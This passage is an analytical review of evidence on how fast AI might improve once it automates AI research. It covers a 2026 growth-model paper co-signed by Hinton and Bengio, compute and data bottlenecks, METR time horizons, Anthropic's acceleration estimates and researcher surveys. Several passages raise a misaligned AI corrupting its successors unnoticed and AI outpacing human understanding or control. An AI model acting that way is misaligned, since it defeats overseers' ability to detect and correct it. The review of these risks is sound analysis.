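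Organisers can attract more signatures by leaving out predictions about speed, but the statement then reveals much less about what its signatories think. Suppose that 50 scientists expect an intelligence explosion and 50 expect gradual progress, and that 30 from each group would sign a short warning about extinction, giving it 60 signatures. If the organisers add a sentence predicting an explosion, all 30 who expect one might still sign, but perhaps only 5 of the others would. The total falls to 35, and the share of signatories who expect an explosion rises from half to 86 per cent.

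Bengio's writing supports this explanation. In July 2024, two months after the Science paper appeared, he wrote that AI might go from human level to superintelligence within months. The paper contains no such estimate, although he was its first author. He may have formed the view later or thought it too uncertain for a scientific journal, but he clearly considered takeoff speed relevant. He and Hinton addressed the subject directly in the September 2026 paper.

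The short statements are better evidence about the concern itself. Hundreds of researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without first agreeing on when AI would reach human level or how fast it would improve afterwards. So people with very different expectations about speed can share that conclusion. An individual signatory's concern might still depend on a short timeline or a sudden jump, and we can only tell whether it does from that person's own reasons.

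## The growth model in the 2026 paper that Hinton and Bengio signed

On 28 September 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed a paper that estimates how fast AI would improve once it had taken over AI research. None of the joint statements contains such an estimate. They signed it with 20 co-authors, including Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan, they wrote in a personal capacity, and the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy.

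Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". Some economists reserve the term for AI ability that becomes infinite in a finite time, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Progress could accelerate as Chan and colleagues describe even if infinite ability is impossible.

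Chan and colleagues are most confident that AI is on track to do most of the work of AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are less confident about what would follow. They write that preliminary evidence, some of it mixed or indirect, suggests an intelligence explosion could happen. The paper gives no probability, so by signing it Hinton and Bengio said that an explosion could happen, but not how likely it is. Chan and colleagues also don't know how large a speedup would be, how long it would last, or whether superhuman AI would speed up the rest of technology, which also depends on experiments and supply chains. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports them as saying that an explosion is far from certain. They want governments to prepare anyway because the stakes are so high.

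### How the loop would work

As AI gets better at research, a company gains the equivalent of a larger and faster research staff. That staff builds better AI, which enlarges the staff again. Two of the co-authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already analysed this loop in 2025. The paper concentrates on software improvements because a company can use better software almost at once, while better chips can take years to manufacture.

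In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues estimate how large the automated staff could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

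This estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's AI, and that OpenAI would use all of its capacity for research and none for customers. But even a hundredth of the central figure would give a company 200,000 extra researchers.

A staff thousands of times larger would not make progress thousands of times faster, but the speedup could still be large. The paper's argument for this is that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or worked ten times more slowly.

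Older technologies have also helped to improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, and this has not caused explosive growth. The paper argues that AI could be different because it might take over a growing share of AI research until it does all of it. But the paper also names four frictions that could stop this feedback loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that take a long time no matter who carries them out.

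### Diminishing returns and r

Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. An automated workforce would have to grow fast enough to make up for both effects.

Whether it would do so depends on the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling research effort doubles the quality of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the quality, r is 2. "Quality" mostly means efficiency, or how much a program can do with a given amount of computing power.

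Suppose that r is 1.4, that AI does all the research, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the research effort then multiplies efficiency by about 2.6, which lets the company run 2.6 times as many researchers, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the same doubling multiplies efficiency by only about 1.6, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. r has much the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, but researchers have tried to measure r.

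The main estimates of r come from the research group Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared growth in the number of published papers with growth in the efficiency of AI software. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, they put a 90 per cent probability on r being between 1.07 and 3.21. The equivalent ranges for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

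Even these wide ranges don't cover all the uncertainty. Papers are a poor measure of effort, since researchers borrow ideas from other fields. Many language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work in computer vision. If a wider measure of effort had grown more slowly than the number of papers, the true r would be higher. Companies were also using far more computing power every year during the period that the estimates cover. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have come from this, in which case r would be lower.

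Ho and Whitfill got an r of about 0.96 when they replaced the number of papers with OpenAI's staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and total research effort both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. Researchers therefore don't know whether r is above or below the threshold.

The measure also captures little about intelligence. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI, but Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. If making researchers twice as clever helps much more than doubling their number, estimates based only on their number understate r. Chan and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to combine gains in efficiency and ability in a single measure.

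### Seventeen months to ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

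growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ ÷ β is above 1.

The paper averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each time the software doubles in quality, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The paper assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the present pace.

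| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months |
| 6th | 1.1 months | 15.1 months |
| 9th | 15 days | 17.2 months |
| 20th | 18 hours | 18.7 months |
| 50th | 17 seconds | just under 18.75 months |

The calculation stops after the ninth doubling. By then about 17 months have passed and the software is 512 times as good as at the start. Progress is a little more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

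The later rows continue the calculation. The total time for any number of doublings cannot exceed 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 18.75 months. The equation therefore implies that software would become infinitely good less than two months after reaching ten times the present pace. The authors say this cannot happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits.

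This doesn't refute the 17-month figure, because an equation can be accurate for a while and then fail. But nothing in the equation shows when it will fail, so it might hold for all nine doublings or for only three.

The value of λ is another reason for caution. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, but because some work is duplicated, progress should be less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope r is more reliable than the separate estimates of λ and β, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

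A lower r changes the result much more. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 1, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before:

| λ | β | r | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | about 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | about 107 months |

In the last case, the ninth doubling takes about two years, and progress has slowed to less than a sixth of its original pace. For two of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, an r of 0.7 is inside the range or just outside it, so we can't dismiss this result as unlikely.

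The value of r determines whether the acceleration sustains itself, but even with a low r, AI could improve a great deal in a rapid burst before progress faded. All three calculations start at today's pace, which assumes that replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers has no immediate effect. If full automation immediately made research ten times as fast, nine doublings would take only about 11 months with an r of 0.7. Progress would slow throughout that period, and by the end it would be about one and a half times as fast as it is today.

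### Whether computing power would hold AI back

AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, which takes a lot of computing power. In a software-driven explosion, the number of researchers rises enormously, but the number of computers hardly changes. A million new ideas may not help much if a company can test only a hundred of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, this would suggest that each can replace the other.

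The result is a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of computers by adding researchers, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

Their second model allows for the possibility that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest models of the day. Although computing power was getting cheaper, the biggest models grew so quickly that an experiment of that size cost more every year. The estimate from this model was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because they make experiments and the largest training runs cheaper by the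 same proportion.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large experiments need to be. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the first model's result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, though the margin of error extends above it.

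Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might get better at this. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale and fairly small ones at small scale, so a company that tested it only on small models might have missed how useful it was.

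Ho and Whitfill considered an intermediate case, in which extra researchers always help but not as much as they would with extra computers. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at OpenAI. In the model they used, this means that r falls to a third of its former value if computing power stays fixed. All their estimates of r then fall below 1, with the highest dropping from 1.9 to about 0.6. If we make the same adjustment to the 17-month calculation, nine doublings take more than 23 years.

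Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their main calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. The 17-month figure therefore depends on the assumption that the most disputed bottleneck doesn't matter.

A shortage of computing power would not necessarily keep progress slow, though. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a formula in which computing power limits progress, with an elasticity that works out at about 0.83. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That would rule out infinite growth, but what is now a year of software progress would take about 12 days.

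### Data and tasks that AI can't do

AI companies have trained their models on text from the internet. By one estimate, the supply of that text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. The companies have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from their own attempts, much as Hinton described. AI research shares some of these advantages, since an AI can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In fields such as biology, feedback is slower and less clear.

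AI might therefore become far better at AI research without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and a broad one would also affect work across the economy. A narrow acceleration would not in itself be a takeoff. The calculation doesn't distinguish narrow acceleration from broad, because it measures only the quality of software.

Tasks that only people can do could also limit the speedup, as a day of human thinking did in the example of Hinton's experiment. More copies of the same AI would not reduce the human share of the work, but more capable AI might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models efficiency and capability separately. In its growth model, greater efficiency lets a company get more research from each unit of computing power, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks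 that need a person. The model does not cover shortages of computing power for experiments.

Chan and colleagues rely here on another growth model, which Davidson and three economists published in 2026. In that model, hard tasks do not prevent an explosion if people automate both software and hardware research fast enough. The model shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

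The loop doesn't yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since companies began using AI agents for programming. They think this figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

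### Why research cycles can't shrink to nothing

Training a leading model can take three months or more, even if AI has done all the preparation. Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of how much such delays would matter. Companies can sometimes improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient methods would shorten training.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August paper from the University of Oxford, Ord (2026) shows why the delays matter so much. In the equation behind the 17-month figure, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, an AI has to build a better AI before the better one can start work, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

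If every cycle takes at least a month, an AI can go through no more than 12 cycles in a year. Each cycle improves it by a finite amount, so it can't become infinitely capable by any date, however large the improvements are. Growth can be infinite in a finite time only if the cycles get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

For example, if the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take exactly a year. But if they take one month, then a half, a third and a quarter of a month, and so on, the total grows without limit, even though each cycle is shorter than the last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that people or AI could make cycles arbitrarily short.

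A minimum cycle time would also limit the 17-month scenario. Suppose that each cycle doubles software quality once. If a cycle takes at least three months, progress can never be more than one and a half times as fast as today, when a doubling takes 4.5 months. If the minimum is a week, progress can become almost 20 times as fast. These figures are only illustrations, since a single cycle might produce several doublings, but they show that the limit depends heavily on the minimum cycle time, which AI companies could measure now.

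Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI replaces people and the cycles get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate, much faster than before. It would then level off as AI approaches some limit, which may be well below the greatest intelligence physically possible. He adds that AI progress could be dangerous even without lasting acceleration, because a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

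### Where the scenario falls on Bostrom's scale

Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas Chan and colleagues calculate how long research would take to become ten times as fast. To compare the two, we have to assume that AI reaches roughly human level when it can do all AI research, and guess how far away superintelligence would then be.

Nine doublings would take about three years and five months at the present pace. If that much progress in software were enough to reach superintelligence, takeoff would last about 17 months. If superintelligence required ten years' worth of progress at the present pace, and research never became more than ten times as fast, takeoff would last about 25 months. Both are moderate on Bostrom's scale. With an r of 0.7 and no initial burst, even the nine doublings would take almost nine years, near the slow end of the moderate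 range.

All of these are far slower than a hard takeoff, since 17 months is more than 70 weeks. But the phrase "months or less" in the authors' definition also covers weeks and days, so the definition does not rule out a hard takeoff. The calculation gives little support for one, because the doublings become that short only in the part the authors reject.

The scenario involves a discontinuity in the rate of progress, which has been fast but fairly steady and would increase tenfold in under a year and a half. It doesn't require a discontinuity in the level of AI capability. At ten times the present pace, AI would gain about ten days' worth of present progress in a day, while the largest jumps in AI Impacts' study were each worth more than ten years of progress.

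The scenario is closer to the early rationalist one in two other respects. The whole loop could run inside a single company, on computers the company already has, and the paper warns that a modest lead could become a decisive one. A 17-month takeoff is also within the two years that Yudkowsky thought his argument could allow.

The authors believe an intelligence explosion would make existing dangers worse and leave people less time to deal with them. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for instance, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. If people took less part in AI research, they might also fail to notice a misaligned AI corrupting its successors. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists a speed limit on the growth of AI's capabilities as one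 response. If governments could enforce such a limit, the length of the takeoff would depend on their decisions as well as on r.

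## What measured AI progress shows about jumps and acceleration

The 17-month scenario starts from the present pace of AI progress, and test results give some evidence of whether that pace is already changing. If AI advanced in sudden jumps, scores would follow a trend for years and then leap far above it. If progress were steady, scores would stay on the trend, and if it were accelerating, the trend would get steeper.

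### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research, and gave AI models the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

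A model's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person, but it can't do every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

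In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, one hour would have grown to only about seven over those 20 months.

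The pace may have changed around 2024 and then held roughly steady. METR (2026) published doubling times for several periods in January, and they already included one shorter than November's:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days |

METR used different tasks for each of the last two rows, so they aren't evidence that growth slowed. An earlier change of tasks alone cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

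Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The most likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which companies use rewards to train to work through a problem before answering. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. People produced this acceleration by finding a better way to train AI, so it isn't evidence that AI had begun to improve itself.

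The horizon estimates are rough. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already felt much too cautious. November's figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast.

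METR's doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which remains untested.

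Two tenfold increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so progress in those years may look faster than it was. This doesn't explain the later growth from 1 hour to 27 hours.

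These figures mostly concern software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### A record worth four months

The Epoch Capabilities Index can measure the size of a jump in AI capabilities. Epoch AI reported in the November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

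A jump worth ten years of progress would raise the record by 140 points at once, and nothing close to that has happened. Anthropic's lead was also short. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the score. This is evidence against the idea that one project will leave all the others behind, but it is weak because companies also have unreleased models.

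The index has been rising by a similar number of points each year, while time horizons have doubled repeatedly, so one graph is a straight line and the other a steep curve, though both describe much the same models. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has an even scale, on which one more point always means the same improvement. Tests can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so nobody can tell from the shape of a curve alone whether ability is accelerating. This objection is weaker against a claim about huge jumps, because a leap from village idiot to Einstein between two releases would stand out on almost any scale.

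### How much AI research AI does

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind both figures, so any mistakes they make in judging AI's contribution affect the estimates. Using a different model as the judge, or a stricter definition of "leading", could produce a very different figure for the same work.

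Even if the 26 per cent is right, it implies only a modest speedup. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

Figures for computer code show a far larger increase. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explains that such a rise needn't mean an equal speedup in research, because when code becomes easier to produce, a company can test many more ideas, including ones it would once have thought too unpromising to try.

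METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure the speedup directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

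Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) states that Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

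### Whether the loop is strong enough

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, makes the most detailed case against an imminent intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects AI to advance extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

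Naam argues that progress keeps getting harder, so companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace. If AI makes researchers twice as productive while the problems become twice as hard, progress stays as fast as before. A company could then depend on AI for much of its research without speeding up. When he wrote in September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

His estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply that less than a doubling of the loop's strength would be enough. The gap shows that the strength of the loop is very uncertain.

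Naam also relies on OpenAI's account of its own research. OpenAI has a strong reason to measure that research, since its researcher Noam Brown reportedly said in September that AI able to do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin. Naam used the company's data in a September essay to argue that the feedback loop was weak, and returned to the subject when OpenAI published more in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons for work inside the company with horizons derived from the Epoch index. For an 80 per cent chance of success, Naam derives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (that estimate works out at about 12 minutes). When he compares the same models, his figure is still 33 times OpenAI's.

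Some of this gap probably comes from his conversion. METR's figure of 27 hours was for a 50 per cent chance of success, and a model's horizon at 80 per cent is always shorter. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in four were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75 per cent of the time and would have no 80 per cent horizon. But these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole 33-fold gap, and Naam is surely right that real work is messier than the tests.

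Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) is the best reply to him, although it wasn't addressed to him. She reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

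Whether the speedup compounds matters more here than a single doubling. Suppose each two years' worth of progress at the old pace doubles the speed of research. A company already working at twice the old speed would need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after and three months for the one after that. If AI instead gave research a single boost, the company would stay at twice the old speed, or slow down as problems got harder.

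METR's assessment weakens Naam's claim that progress shows no sign of speeding up, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to keep going. Anthropic's progress also depends on how many people and computers it has, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a shortage of computing power that isn't visible when research runs at twice its old speed might still stop it from becoming ten times as fast.

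So r could be above or below 1 even if researchers use AI heavily. It would be better evidence if a company kept its staff and computing power fixed and its research still sped up with each new model.

### What a smooth trend can hide

The record so far fits accelerating growth better than a sudden jump or a constant pace. As Christiano predicted, AI has begun to speed up research before it can do all of it. But progress could still change pace sharply, because the human share of the work limits the speedup until very little of it is left. If AI did its share of the research instantly and nothing else held it back, the speedup would be:

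| Share of research that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 times |
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 5 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times |

AI's share of research work could rise by ten percentage points a year without any jump in its abilities. The step from 10 to 20 per cent would hardly be noticeable, but the step from 80 to 90 would double the speed of research, and this would be hard to foresee from years of smoothly rising scores.

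Tests may also be worst at measuring the work that people still do. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on them. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. This weakness could hold research back for years if it lasts, but progress could speed up quickly if a better training method removed it. Scores on tasks with checkable answers would not have predicted that change.

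An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon on METR's measure. No finite number of doublings would reach that, so growth in horizons must speed up beyond its current trend at some point if AI is ever to get there. METR has little data on how sharply growth would speed up, and in one prominent forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

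## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' expectations

Smoothly rising test scores are compatible with very different forecasts, and the scientists best known for warning about AI may not share their colleagues' expectations. Surveys cover far more researchers and put the same questions to all of them. In most surveys, researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive, and in a few they also estimate how quickly AI would then far surpass human abilities.

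### Superintelligence within two years

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 to assume that AI would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

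AI Impacts has since asked a similar question three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest round, from October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at any of six leading AI venues. Each person saw only some of the questions, so fewer than 300 answered this one. The table gives the median answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Far better than people within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
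|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 10 per cent | 75 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 213 | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 371 | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 281 | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |

A hard takeoff, lasting days or weeks, would also be over within two years, so at least half the respondents in each survey gave it a chance of 10 per cent or less. The answers are much less informative about slower takeoffs, because researchers who expected a takeoff to last 3 years could have given the same answers as those who expected 29.

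The consistent median of 10 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems. Müller and Bostrom measured takeoff from the point when AI could match a typical person in most professions. AI Impacts measured it from the point when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by which time they would already be far ahead at many tasks. Takeoff from that later point should be shorter, yet the median answer was the same. Many respondents may have meant only that a two-year takeoff was unlikely but possible.

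Müller and Bostrom's sample leaned towards people with an interest in the subject. They invited 549 people and 170 replied, about 68 per cent of whom had attended conferences that the two men had organised or hosted. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises the survey for this. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI research, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the sample was biased.

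The respondents most like Hinton, Bengio and Russell came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. They gave a median chance of 5 per cent for a takeoff within 2 years and 50 per cent for one within 30, both lower than for the whole sample. But only 29 of the 100 replied, almost a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

### How many researchers accept the explosion argument

AI Impacts has also asked researchers how likely it is that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In its version of the argument, AI that does nearly all research and development speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was the middle option, 41 to 60 per cent.

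Answers varied widely around that median. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 per cent of respondents considered the argument likely or quite likely, 21 per cent considered it about as likely as not, and 50 per cent considered it unlikely or quite unlikely.

People can accept this argument without expecting a fast takeoff. In another question, respondents gave a median chance of 20 per cent that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and 80 per cent within 30 years. A researcher who expects a tenfold speedup to take four years could call the argument correct and still think two years far too short. The word "could" also makes the argument easier to accept. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial probability.

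Other answers in the survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to have an even chance of existing, the combined answer was 17 years. When it asked other respondents how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 or 40 years, their answers implied an even chance after 34 years. The takeoff questions also used fixed periods, of 2 and 30 years. If the wording had the same effect there, researchers might have predicted shorter takeoffs if asked how long a takeoff would last.

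Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey, though its checks found no sign that the low response rate had distorted the results much. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, funded the survey, but the respondents came from across the field. Bengio was among the respondents who let AI Impacts publish their names, but his answers are not public.

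AI Impacts had listed no newer survey round on its blog by January 2026, so its latest figures predate reasoning models and the use of AI for much of the work at AI companies.

### Interviews about automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

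Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the transcripts include doubts about explosive growth, often because of shortages of computing power or data. Two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

At least 11 of the 16 interviewees who doubted an explosion still considered automated research one of the most urgent dangers, since only five of all those interviewed did not name it as a top risk. In 18 transcripts, interviewees say automation would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Both reasons depend on AI speeding up but don't require a runaway explosion, which helps explain how someone could doubt an explosion and still worry about automation.

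The doubts are hard to interpret because interviewees may have understood "intelligence explosion" differently. The interviewers used one version of the definition in which it produces exponential growth in AI's capabilities, and another in which it produces explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". Neither version specifies a length of time. METR's time horizons already grow exponentially, so a researcher could easily accept the first version and reject the second.

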